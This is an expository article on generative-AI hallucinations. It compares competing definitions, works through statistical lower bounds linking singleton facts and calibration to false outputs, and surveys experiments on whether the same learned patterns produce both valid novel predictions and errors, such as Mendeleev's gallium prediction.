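# AI hallucinations as generalisations from training data, and how to tell them from valid novel predictions

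## What counts as a hallucination and what counts as a novel prediction

Generative AI models are programs trained on a large collection of examples to produce text, images, molecular structures or other complex data. Some of their output is false. For example, chatbots have cited court cases that never took place, and image models have drawn hands with six fingers. A false output is a hallucination if the model introduced the error rather than copying it from its training data or the user's prompt. Generative models also produce true statements and accurate structures that appear nowhere in their training data, and scientists use this ability to predict how proteins fold, for example. An output about a case absent from the training data is a novel prediction, and it is valid if it is true.

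One explanation of hallucinations is that they come from the same process as valid novel predictions. Models generalise by applying patterns learned from examples to new cases, where the patterns may or may not hold. Testing this explanation requires some agreement about which outputs count as hallucinations, and researchers use at least three definitions.

### From examples to a probability distribution

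Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, until the model gives high probability to data like the training examples. The trained model defines a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible output. The model generates an output by sampling from this distribution, which means drawing one at random, with likelier outputs drawn more often.

For a language model, the kind behind chatbots, the outputs are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, treat a language model as simply a distribution D over such sequences. The log-probability of a whole text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

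log D(t₁ … tₘ) = Σᵢ log D(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The same model can predict the next word of a person's text or write a text of its own, and the two uses have different requirements. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because of its reviews. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working correctly, but a chatbot that makes up whole sentences like this one will nearly always write something false, even though the sentences are typical of what people write.

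Diffusion models, which are common for images and now used for some scientific data, learn their distribution by removing random noise that developers add to the training examples. To generate a picture or molecule, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

A model that could only repeat its examples would make few errors of its own, but it would be little more than a search engine. *From Hallucination to Reliability* (Rathkopf, 2026), a philosophical study of generative AI in science, includes generalisation in its definition of a generative model and argues that none can avoid hallucination altogether. There are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. No training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them, so a model has to produce outputs where the data constrain it only weakly, and some of those outputs will be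 wrong.

This argument gives no error rate, and the size of the space matters less than whether a rule connects the unseen cases to the seen ones. There are even more pairs of 100-digit numbers than such proteins, yet one short rule determines which number in any pair is larger.

### Arbitrary facts, systematic facts and calibration

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones. That 572 is less than 120,523 is a systematic fact, because it follows from a rule that a model can learn from other pairs of numbers. A person's birthday and what a stranger ate last Tuesday are arbitrary facts. No rule implies them, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. Kalai and Vempala prove a lower bound on how often certain models state falsehoods about arbitrary facts, even after training on error-free data, but find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about systematic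 facts. They add that people may prefer to call mistakes about systematic facts errors of reasoning or arithmetic. Much of what scientists want to know probably lies between the two kinds. For example, the density of an undiscovered metal doesn't follow from the densities of neighbouring elements as strictly as a sum follows from its terms, but it is less arbitrary than a birthday.

The bound applies to calibrated models, meaning those whose probabilities match actual frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) applies this to language models by requiring that, among the statements a model rates near some probability q, a share q are factual. Calibration is a weak requirement, because even a useless forecaster can meet it by giving the yearly average chance of rain every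 morning.

Kalai and Vempala use a slightly different version of calibration, which compares how often a model generates a piece of information with how often it occurs in natural language. The two versions can conflict. If a popular myth appears in one text in a thousand, a model calibrated to language will repeat it about as often, whereas a model calibrated to truth should rate it as improbable. Kalai and Vempala remove the conflict by assuming that the training data contain only facts.

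### Three definitions of hallucination

Critics of the word "hallucination", which in medicine means perceiving something that isn't there, object that it implies that software has a mind. Some prefer "confabulation", psychologists' term for invented memories that fill a gap. Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for talk produced without regard for whether it is true. Rathkopf grants that the comparison with perception is misleading but thinks the word is too entrenched to replace, and Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) take the same view in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*.

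Disagreement about what the word covers has larger consequences. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage saying Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on factual questions might call it correct. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition assumes a reference world for judging claims, a view of which parts of that world the model can access, and a policy for settling conflicts between sources. Together, these determine whether each claim is true, false or unknown. This framework is useful because the main definitions differ mostly in their reference world.

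Researchers in machine translation and summarisation judged outputs against the input document. On this source-based definition, a summary contains a hallucination if it makes any claim the document doesn't support, even if the claim is true. The hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the document and extrinsic if it adds something that can't be verified from the document. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong.

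A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) got quite different results in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries written by the model BART. They found 441 items that the article didn't support but that were true, and 421 that were neither supported nor verifiably true. In one summary, BART correctly expanded "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from the models, because BART had prior training on general text and the 2020 study found that such models made the highest share of true additions. The studies also counted different units, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

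Chatbots often answer without any source document, so some researchers judge their answers against the training data instead. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, keeps "intrinsic" for conflict with the input and redefines "extrinsic" as inconsistency with the training data. It separates both from factuality, which is correctness about the world. In its example, a model whose training data end in September 2023 says that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. By late 2024 that answer is wrong, but it doesn't count as a hallucination because it matches the training data. Conversely, if a model reads a document placing the 2024 Olympics on Mars and reports that, according to the document, they took place in Paris, it has hallucinated, even though the Games did take place in Paris.

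Bang and colleagues have practical reasons for this separation. Judging factuality requires an outside authority, which may be hard to find or controversial. The remedies also differ, because training a model to decline when unsure reduces unsupported claims but adds no knowledge. The definition is harder to apply than to state, though. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same separation and notes that, for common question sets, researchers generally haven't established whether the answers were in the training data.

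For image models, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, give a mathematical definition of the same family. If q(x) is the density of the real data distribution at output x, the hallucinations are the set

H_ε(q) = {x : q(x) < ε}

with ε at zero or vanishingly small. In one of their artificial datasets, no picture ever contains the same shape twice, so a generated picture with two triangles is a hallucination.

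Rathkopf rejects the training data as a standard. Scientists study data in order to learn about something else, which he calls the target phenomenon: the protein, the atmosphere, the patient. Data carry the accidents of instruments and sampling, and a model output that resembles the data may still be wrong about the target. On his definition, an output is a hallucination if it meets three conditions:

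1. It misrepresents its target, under the usual reading of outputs of that kind.
2. The misrepresentation is unintended, a by-product of generation and not a simplification that someone chose.
3. The model's own generative activity produced the misrepresentation, which did not come in with the training data or the input.

The phrase about the usual reading matters because an output isn't true or false until someone takes it to stand for something. Rathkopf's example is a website of computer-generated cat pictures. The pictures misrepresent when read as photographs, since a photograph depicts a particular animal and these animals don't exist, but they are informative when read as samples of what cats look like. A viewer who knows where the pictures came from won't be misled, but they still misrepresent under the usual reading, much as an optical illusion is still an illusion after someone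 has measured the lines.

The third condition is the hardest to apply. Training shapes everything a model does, as Rathkopf acknowledges, so it can be unclear whether a model inherited an error or produced it. If a model merges two misleading web pages into a claim that neither page makes, either answer seems defensible. Someone who cannot search the training data often cannot tell a copied error from a new one.

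### Six hard cases

The definitions agree about ordinary blunders. The table sets out where they part, by asking of each case whether it is a hallucination.

| Case | Reference: training data | Reference: a given source | Reference: the target (Rathkopf) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error copied from the training data | No | Yes, if the source lacks it | No |
| Invented citation | Yes | Yes, if the source lacks it | Yes |
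| Lucky guess that is true | Yes | Yes, if the source lacks it | No |
| True statement nobody has recorded | Yes, unless inference counts as support | Yes, unless it follows from the source | No |
| Deliberate idealisation | No, if the data contain others like it | Yes, if the source lacks it | No |
| Gallium's properties, stated in 1871 | Yes, unless inference counts as support | Yes, unless it follows from the source | No |

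The source-based definition cannot classify any of the six when the user supplies no source, which limits its use for most questions people ask chatbots.

Researchers disagree, even within the same camp, about whether errors copied from training data count as hallucinations. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025), another benchmark, sorts false outputs into misremembered training data, errors already present in the training data, and fabrications, and calls all three hallucinations. That is reasonable for a user who only wants to know whether to trust an answer, but less so for explaining errors, because a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has reproduced the data correctly, and cleaner data would fix the error.

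Invented citations are the standard example of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting invented cases. But such citations are hard to classify under a definition based on probability density, because a good fake looks just like a real reference, with a plausible author, title and year. It falls outside the distribution only if one checks which works exist, and that check compares the citation with the world rather than with the distribution.

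A physics answer that treats a pulley as weightless is false of every real pulley. Physicists introduce such idealisations on purpose and allow for them in their conclusions, which is why the idealisations do not count as hallucinations under Rathkopf's second condition. The people involved must intend the idealisation. If a model leaves out friction in a problem where friction determines the answer, and nobody asked it to, the omission is an error.

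The remaining cases are the ones that matter for discovery. The Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the known elements by atomic weight, saw that their properties recurred at intervals, and found gaps. *Prediction and the Periodic Table* (Scerri and Worrall, 2001) describes how he predicted the missing elements. His 1869 table has the entry "?=68" in the row of aluminium, and that year he suggested that missing elements resembling aluminium and silicon would have a specific gravity (density relative to water) of about 6. By 1871 he had provisionally named the one resembling aluminium eka-aluminium and described it more fully. In 1875 the French chemist Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran found gallium, which has an atomic weight of about 69 and, on modern measurements, a density of 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre.

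Suppose a model trained on the chemistry of 1871 had produced the same description, though no document in its training data mentioned such a metal. Whether Bang and colleagues' definition makes the description a hallucination depends on what "inconsistent with the training data" means. It has to mean something like "unsupported by the data", not just "contradicted by the data", because one of their own examples is a model describing a Hong Kong bookshop that doesn't exist, and presumably no document denies that it exists. If support requires a document that states the claim, then a model hallucinates whenever it states a truth that no document records, even if it has only compared two numbers correctly.

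If support includes inference, the gallium prediction counts as supported, but so might the claim about the bookshop's "unique collection", which the model presumably inferred from how people describe bookshops. Judging which inference is sound requires knowledge of metals and bookshops, which checking against the training data was supposed to make unnecessary.

Rathkopf makes a similar objection to Aithal and colleagues. In science, an output that falls between clusters of known examples may be an error or a discovery, and a filter that discards all such outputs will discard both. The objection is slightly unfair to the formula, because q is the real distribution, not the finite training set, so a permitted picture missing from the training set is not a hallucination by their definition. But Aithal and colleagues know q because they wrote the rule for the pictures. Nobody in 1871 knew the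 full list of elements, so a chemist with such a filter would have had to estimate q from the known ones.

A prediction can also be more accurate than the data it contradicts. According to the Linda Hall Library's *Paul Emile Lecoq de Boisbaudran*, the density Mendeleev predicted for gallium was more accurate than the one measured by the element's discoverer. A model that repeated the published measurement would have given the wrong density, even though its answer matched the data.

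The target-based definition classifies all of these cases correctly, but only once someone has checked the prediction. Mendeleev's gallium was later found, but the gases lighter than hydrogen that he proposed in the early 1900s, to stand at the head of his table, do not exist. Before anyone had checked, the correct label for either prediction was "unknown", the third value that Liu and colleagues allow. Rathkopf's conditions define a hallucination, but recognising one in time is a separate problem, which gets harder the newer the claim is.

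### Truth, novelty and justification

Much of the confusion about these cases comes from failing to separate whether an output is true, whether it is new, and whether there was good reason to believe it. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define hallucination as fluent content that is factually inaccurate "or unsupported by external evidence". Under this definition, a true output can count as a hallucination if it lacks external evidence, and the survey notes that extrinsic hallucinations can often be accurate.

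Chen and Wang (2025), in *Valuable Hallucinations*, conflate truth with novelty. They propose that some hallucinations are valuable because they describe things that don't exist yet but could, such as a design for a building that nobody has built. But a design is a proposal, and it would be an error only if presented as an existing building. Their other example, a model's explanation of "CCCC formulas" in chemistry, is false because no such formulas exist, even if a chemist might find it suggestive. They also report that a prompt asking for reasoning and a confidence level raised the valuable share of hallucinations from 6.45% (8 of 124) to 7.92% (8 of 101). The number of valuable hallucinations stayed the same while the number of others fell.

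Almost any combination of answers can occur. If a model correctly guesses an obscure person's birthday, its answer is true and new relative to its data, but the model had no good reason for it. It is clearer to call this guess unjustified than to call a true statement a hallucination. Still, the case is the best argument for Bang and colleagues' definition, because lucky and unlucky guesses come from the same process and both lack justification, so it seems odd to call only the unlucky ones hallucinations. A prediction can also be well founded and false. It stays dry on one in ten of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain, and she had good reason for her forecasts on those days too.

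Novelty also needs a careful definition, because a statement can be missing from a model's training data and still be common knowledge in some laboratory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a different test from the early literature in philosophy of science, which called an empirical consequence of a theory a prediction if no one had verified it when the theory was constructed, and an accommodation if someone had.

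Scholars have long disagreed about whether a theory gains more support from predicting new facts than from accommodating known ones, and Mendeleev's periodic table is a common example. Scerri and Worrall argue that experts gave at least as much weight to the table's fit with known elements, its corrections to accepted atomic weights and its later accommodation of argon as to its predictions. They find little evidence for the popular account, in which chemists largely ignored the table until gallium was discovered. If they are right, the 62 elements known in 1871 already gave chemists good reason to take eka-aluminium, the predicted element later identified as gallium, seriously. With AI models, timing does help to rule out memorisation, since a model cannot have memorised a result that nobody had published when its training ended.

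Rathkopf argues that discovery and justification are not so separate in practice, because scientists have to judge which of an AI's suggestions are reliable enough to pursue. He is replying to a position he attributes to the philosopher Eamon Duede, that AI in science is a tool for discovery. On this view, AI suggests hypotheses and scientists use experiments to decide which to believe, so the AI's reliability hardly matters. How much it matters to judge reliability before testing seems to depend on how much time and money the test takes. A two-week weather forecast can be checked against the weather two weeks later, but a proposed drug may need years of trials, and someone has to decide beforehand, on whatever grounds there are, whether to run them.

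## Why rare facts make false statements likely

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound applies to arbitrary facts. Any finite collection of text leaves out some facts that its source could have supplied. A calibrated model produces statements absent from its training data about as often as new text from the same source would contain them. Those statements would be true in the new text, but most of the model's would be false, because the training data doesn't show which unseen statements are true, and false ones vastly outnumber true ones. The model therefore produces false statements about as often as new text would contain new facts.

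### The assumptions

Kalai and Vempala imagine a source that produces documents at random, each stating at most one fact. A model trains on n of these documents, none containing errors, and then writes its own without a prompt. Real training data contain many errors, and real users ask misleading questions, so one would expect real models to hallucinate more. Kalai and Vempala concede that real models could instead hallucinate less, for example if documents with several facts reduce hallucination.

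"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" assumes that true statements are rare among plausible ones. For every lunch that somebody ate last Tuesday, a great many combinations of person, dish and restaurant never happened. The paper assumes that the ratio of true statements to false ones is at most e^(−s), so a larger s means truths are rarer.

Kalai and Vempala also assume that, after training, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, an assumption they call regularity. For example, even many lunch reports in the training data would give no evidence that a stranger had the tuna rather than the soup. In its strict form, regularity also requires the unseen statements to have the same expected frequency in the source.

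The size of the bound then depends on how well calibrated the model is. To measure this, sort the statements into groups, so that the model gives all the statements in a group roughly the same probability. Then compare that probability with the group's average probability in the source. If g(y) is the model's probability for statement y, and p is the source's distribution, the miscalibration is

Mis = ½ Σ_B Σ_{y in B} | p(B)/|B| − g(y) |

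where B runs over the groups and |B| is the number of statements in a group. Like the forecaster who always gives the yearly average, a model that gives every possible statement the same probability has a miscalibration of zero, although nearly everything it says is false.

### Estimating what the data leave out

The argument depends on the size of the missing mass, which is the total probability, in the source, of true statements that the training data don't contain. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of singletons, facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents.

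This works because the documents came in random order, so any of them could have been the last to arrive. The last document brings a new fact exactly when that fact is a singleton, meaning that no other document contains it. The share of singletons therefore estimates how often the last document brings a new fact, and the next document should bring one about as often. If a million one-fact documents contain 150,000 singletons, the missing mass is about 15%. For n documents, the error of the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whatever the distribution of facts.

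The denominator is the number of documents, not the number of distinct facts, so a famous fact that appears in a thousand documents counts a thousand times. A collection can therefore contain many obscure facts and still have a small missing mass if most of its text is about well-known things.

Even a training set that covers much of the web can contain many facts that appear only once. Kalai and Vempala point out that minutes of public meetings and similar posts are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats, and that developers work to remove duplicates from their data. They add that in many kinds of data a constant share of the distinct items appears exactly once, even as the collection grows. For a fixed source, the missing mass still falls as the data grow, though it may do so slowly, because the common items take up more and more of the documents.

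### The bound

Let n₁ be the number of singletons and δ the chance of failure that one is willing to accept. Kalai and Vempala's simplest result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ n₁/n − Mis − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The hallucination rate is the probability that the model generates a false statement. The first term is the Good–Turing estimate, and the second is the miscalibration. The third term accounts for the chance that an unseen statement happens to be true, and the last accounts for sampling error in the estimate.

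For the million documents with 150,000 singletons, at 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the last term is √(6 ln 120 / 1,000,000), or about 0.005. If the model is perfectly calibrated and truths are so rare that the third term is negligible, its hallucination rate is at least about 14.5%.

The third term, which equals 60e^(−s) at 95% confidence, isn't always negligible. If there is one true statement for every million false ones, the term is 0.00006. But a birthday has only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is about 0.16 and the bound falls below zero. In this form, the result works best for statements with many details to get wrong.

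The proof rests on one identity. Let U be the set of unseen statements. The training data contain no errors, so every false statement is in U, and

hallucination rate = g(U) − g(true statements in U)

Calibration keeps g(U), the model's total probability for unseen statements, close to the missing mass. Regularity and the rarity of truths keep the model's probability for unseen true statements close to zero, because a model with no basis for favouring one unseen statement over another will rarely generate a true one.

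Kalai and Vempala also show that these assumptions can't establish a much higher lower bound on the hallucination rate. They describe an algorithm that repeats known facts most of the time and, with probability n₁/n, picks an unseen statement at random. It would make a terrible language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most n₁/n.

The bound applies separately to each type of fact. If half of all posts about lunch state a fact that appears nowhere else, a calibrated model should be wrong in about half of what it writes about lunches. Few references to books and articles should be singletons, because authors list their work on web pages and CVs, and indexes and other papers repeat the details. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why models invent citations, the best-known kind of hallucination. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may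 be the cause, since a model has to store a vast number of titles along with everything else it learns. If so, a model may get a fact wrong even when its training data states it many times.

### Generating a statement and recognising a valid one

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument and apply it to models that answer questions. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

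Their argument compares generating a valid statement with recognising one. They set up a test in which half the items are valid statements from the source, and half are errors drawn evenly from the set E of all plausible errors. The task is to label each item valid or invalid. Any language model can do this task if one labels a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If V is the set of valid statements, then

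error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − gap

The gap is the difference between how often the model and the source produce statements above the threshold. It measures miscalibration only at that threshold, so requiring a small gap is a weaker requirement than Kalai and Vempala's.

The factor of 2 comes from considering each kind of labelling mistake. One kind is a false statement above the threshold. Errors fill half the test and are spread evenly, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it, but the model generates this one with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is over twice as much. The other kind is a valid statement below the threshold. If the gap is small, the model produces low-probability statements about as often as the source does. There are too few valid statements to account for much of that output, since each gets a probability of at most 1/|E|, so most of it must be errors.

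The gap should be small after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which developers fit the model to its data. If the model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, multiplying all their probabilities by the same number would improve its fit. Good training should already have made such an easy improvement. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 provide some evidence for this. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. But good calibration on four options does not establish good calibration over everything a model might write, which is hard to measure.

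For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the others. The training data contain N examples, which either give the answer or say "I don't know", and both count as valid. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singletons/N − 2/|E_q| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − gap

where |E_q| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays this is 364, so the second term is only about 0.005, and the theorem covers a case that the 2024 bound can't handle. It needs more data, though. If 15% of the examples are singletons and the gap is zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of less than 3%, and a billion guarantee about 14%.

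Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This rate assumes that questions about each birthday come up as often as they do in that data. Einstein's birthday comes up often and models rarely miss it, while a birthday that appears only in an obituary is much harder. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives country capitals as a contrasting example. Nearly all capitals appear many times in the data, so the bound is close to zero, and models seldom get them wrong.

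Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data would not stop a calibrated model from making false statements, because it must give answers about as often as they appear in that data. Some questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen, and it would have to say "I don't know" more often than the phrase appears in the data to decline them all.

The comparison with classification also covers errors about systematic facts. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although there is only one. The question contains the information needed to answer it, but the model receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues also list errors in the training data, questions unlike any in the data, and problems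 that are too hard to compute. Rare facts are one of several causes of false statements, and the only one for which there is a formula.

### Tests on small models

Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the formula in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. The training statements came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year. After writing "drama", a bigram model chooses a year based only on how often each year followed that word in training, so it can easily give the wrong year for the film.

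Miao and Kearns controlled the share of singletons by repeating some facts more than others. They trained each model on 10,000 statements and had it generate another 10,000. The hallucination rate rose in roughly a straight line, from about 0% with no singletons to about 50% when every fact was a singleton. Under the formula, a perfectly calibrated model would have to hallucinate almost 100% of the time in that last case. The models must therefore have been badly calibrated, and measured miscalibration did rise with the share of singletons. The exact relation varied a lot between models and data, so Miao and Kearns treat the formula as a guide to the direction of the effect.

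They then trained four small language models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on 10,000 invented biographies. Again, data with fewer singletons led to fewer hallucinations. The formula also implies that worse calibration could allow a lower hallucination rate, and they tested this by repeating some of the training examples. When they repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last third of training, the smaller T5 model's hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%, and its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same.

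The 40% figure probably overstates what developers could expect. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8–10%. Most current chatbots are closer in design to GPT-2 than to T5.

Miao and Kearns think repetition works by making the model overconfident about a few facts, so that it states things it knows well more often and guesses less often. This is a drawback if one also wants the model to say new things. They warn that repetition might damage a model's ability to learn rules, such as those of arithmetic, but leave the question open.

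### Whether a badly calibrated model can avoid the problem

If calibration forces a model to hallucinate, one could try to build a model that is badly calibrated on purpose. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this isn't enough, so long as the model still produces unseen statements. They keep the assumptions that truths are rare and that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and they drop calibration. In their terms, a model innovates if it gives any probability at all to statements outside its training data. If there are at most K true statements and |U| unseen ones, a model that innovates also hallucinates with a probability of at least

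1 − K/|U|

Each of the |U| unseen statements has the same chance of being true, and at most K of them are true. Any unseen statement that the model might produce is therefore true with a probability of at most K/|U|. If it is false, the model hallucinates at least some of the time.

Taken alone, this doesn't say much. Language models commonly give every string of words some probability, however tiny, and Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that any such model hallucinates occasionally. The important question is how often. Das and Srivastava answer it with a second result, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

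hallucination rate ≥ g(U) × (1 − K/(δ|U|))

Here g(U) is the share of the model's output that is new. If at most one unseen statement in a million is true, then at least 99.998% of the new output is false, with 95% confidence.

Birthdays show why calibration makes so little difference. Suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday. It might spread its guesses over the whole year, or it might confidently answer 1 January every time. Das and Srivastava describe this as a choice between scattering and spiking. If birthdays are evenly distributed, both strategies are wrong 364 times out of 365, because only one date is right for each person.

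Das and Srivastava's bound doesn't contain the training set size, n, so under their assumptions more data will not make a model's new statements any more reliable. When Kalai and Vempala assume only that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and not that they are equally frequent, their bound has an error term that grows with n, so it guarantees nothing for a large enough training set. This left some hope that a very large training set could eliminate hallucination.

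More data can still reduce how many new statements a calibrated model makes, because the missing mass shrinks. Das and Srivastava give a version of their bound that starts from the missing mass, but it divides that mass by K + 1, so it guarantees almost nothing in a world with a million facts. The claim that more data can't prevent hallucination is therefore right about the share of new statements that are false, but it doesn't rule out a fall in the total number of false statements.

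The paper's experiment adds less than its proofs. It trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and used them to generate text. A human and four language models then judged whether each text could be a review. The share of texts that failed closely followed the share that were new. But the texts that fail this test are mostly garbled, and the test doesn't check whether a fluent review is true.

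### What counts as true, and what "inevitable" means

In this framework, a fact is any statement that the source has some chance of producing. Das and Srivastava point out that, by this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it outputs something absent from Wikipedia. Even a true statement counts as a hallucination if no encyclopedia would print it, so this is one of the definitions that judge outputs against the training data rather than the world.

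That apparent flaw matters less than one might expect. Kalai and Vempala note that their results would hold whichever statements were true, as long as truths remained rare. If unseen truths are both rare and impossible to tell from falsehoods, a model will almost never produce one, so it hardly matters how one classifies the few it does produce. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that unseen truths can't be told from falsehoods.

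A model can also avoid the bound by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never hallucinates. A model that only recited its training documents wouldn't hallucinate either, since the framework assumes those documents are all true. Neither system imitates its source well, because new text from the source would contain new facts.

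The claim that hallucination is inevitable therefore applies to models that imitate text. A model that produces new arbitrary facts as often as its source does will get most of them wrong. The theorems don't imply that any particular answer must be false, or that a developer must release such a model. Kalai and Vempala write that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", and note that developers already use further training to reduce hallucination, though it makes models somewhat less calibrated. Most tests of language models work against this training, because they give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

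### When unseen facts follow rules

The calculator also shows the limits of Das and Srivastava's theorem. It is innovative in their sense because it can produce sums that appear in no document, yet all of these sums are correct. The theorem doesn't apply to sums because it assumes that unseen statements are equally likely to be true, and systematic facts such as sums break that assumption.

The same assumption rules out most of what scientists hope to get from these models. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, no model can do better than chance at picking out a true one. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) revises the assumption because it leaves essentially no probability for discovery. The bound can't show that new predictions in chemistry or biology will mostly be false, because it assumes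 that the data give no evidence about which predictions are true.

The bound can still be useful when weak patterns make some unseen statements likelier than others. Kalai and Vempala prove a version in which an unseen statement can be up to r times likelier than average, which multiplies the third term of the bound by r. If there is one truth for every billion falsehoods, and the likeliest unseen statement is a million times likelier than average, the term is only 0.06 at 95% confidence. If it is ten million times likelier, the term is 0.6, which is enough to make the bound uninformative in most cases.

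Some people eat the same lunch in the same place every day, and Kalai and Vempala exclude them from their example because their lunches are too predictable. A model that had learned such a person's habits could correctly predict her lunch on a day that no document describes, but it would also predict her usual lunch on a day when she ate something else.

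## How the same learned pattern gives true and false outputs

One learned pattern can produce both true and false outputs, as with the predicted lunches. Researchers have looked for this shared origin in several kinds of model. The most direct test used language models and facts about fictional people.

### Inferences about invented people

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on statements about 100 invented people. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The people formed five groups of 20, each sharing a fact, such as living in Paris, and an implication, such as speaking French. The training statements gave the fact for all 100 people but the implication for only 20, four in each group. The researchers tested whether the models would infer the implication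 for the other 80, for example that Raul speaks French, after training that only said he lives in Paris.

This requires out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing inferences from facts that were in the training data but aren't in the prompt. These inferences can extend surprisingly far beyond the subject of the training. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model learned to give 19th-century names for birds and then generally behaved as if it came from the 19th century.

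Huang and colleagues ran their test with one real link, between cities and languages, and four false or arbitrary ones. For one of the four, they scrambled the languages, so that people in Paris spoke Mandarin. The other three linked countries of birth to programming languages, professions to disliked colours, and sports to kinds of music. Each model ranked ten candidate answers by probability, and the score was the average position of the answer that fitted the link, counting from 0 for first place.

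| Link | Gemma-2-9B | OLMo-7B | Qwen-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and language, real | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| City and language, scrambled | 0.19 | 1.33 | 4.55 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| Country and programming language | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Profession and disliked colour | 1.64 | 1.84 | 0.82 | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Sport and music | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.63 |

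All five models extended the real link almost perfectly. The baseline for the other rows is an average rank of 2, which a model would get if it had learned only that the answer should be a language and put the five languages first in random order. The models did better than this in 17 of the 20 cases with a false or arbitrary link, though sometimes only slightly. Qwen-2 failed to learn two of the links, and its average rank of 4.55 is about what a random ordering of all ten candidates would give.

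These scores somewhat overstate the models' performance. The results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and Huang and colleagues reported results for whichever of six rates scored best on the test questions themselves. The scores are also mean ranks rather than error rates. A model scoring 0.15 nearly always put the linked answer first, but a model scoring 1.84 may rarely have done so.

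A second experiment used 500 real people from the question set PopQA and paired each of ten birthplaces with one of ten sports at random. The training data included the sport for half of the people. For the rest, the linked sport had a mean rank between 0.68 and 3.30, compared with 4.5 for a random ordering of the ten sports. So the models also extended an arbitrary link to real names, about which they may already have learned something different.

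### Why training fills the gap

A model could fit all of these training statements without inferring anything about Raul. To find out why models do infer something, Huang and colleagues studied a much simpler model with a single layer of attention, the component that lets a language model combine information from different words. The layer multiplies its input by two matrices, or tables of numbers, in turn. Replacing the two matrices with their product, a single matrix, gives a model that can represent the same functions.

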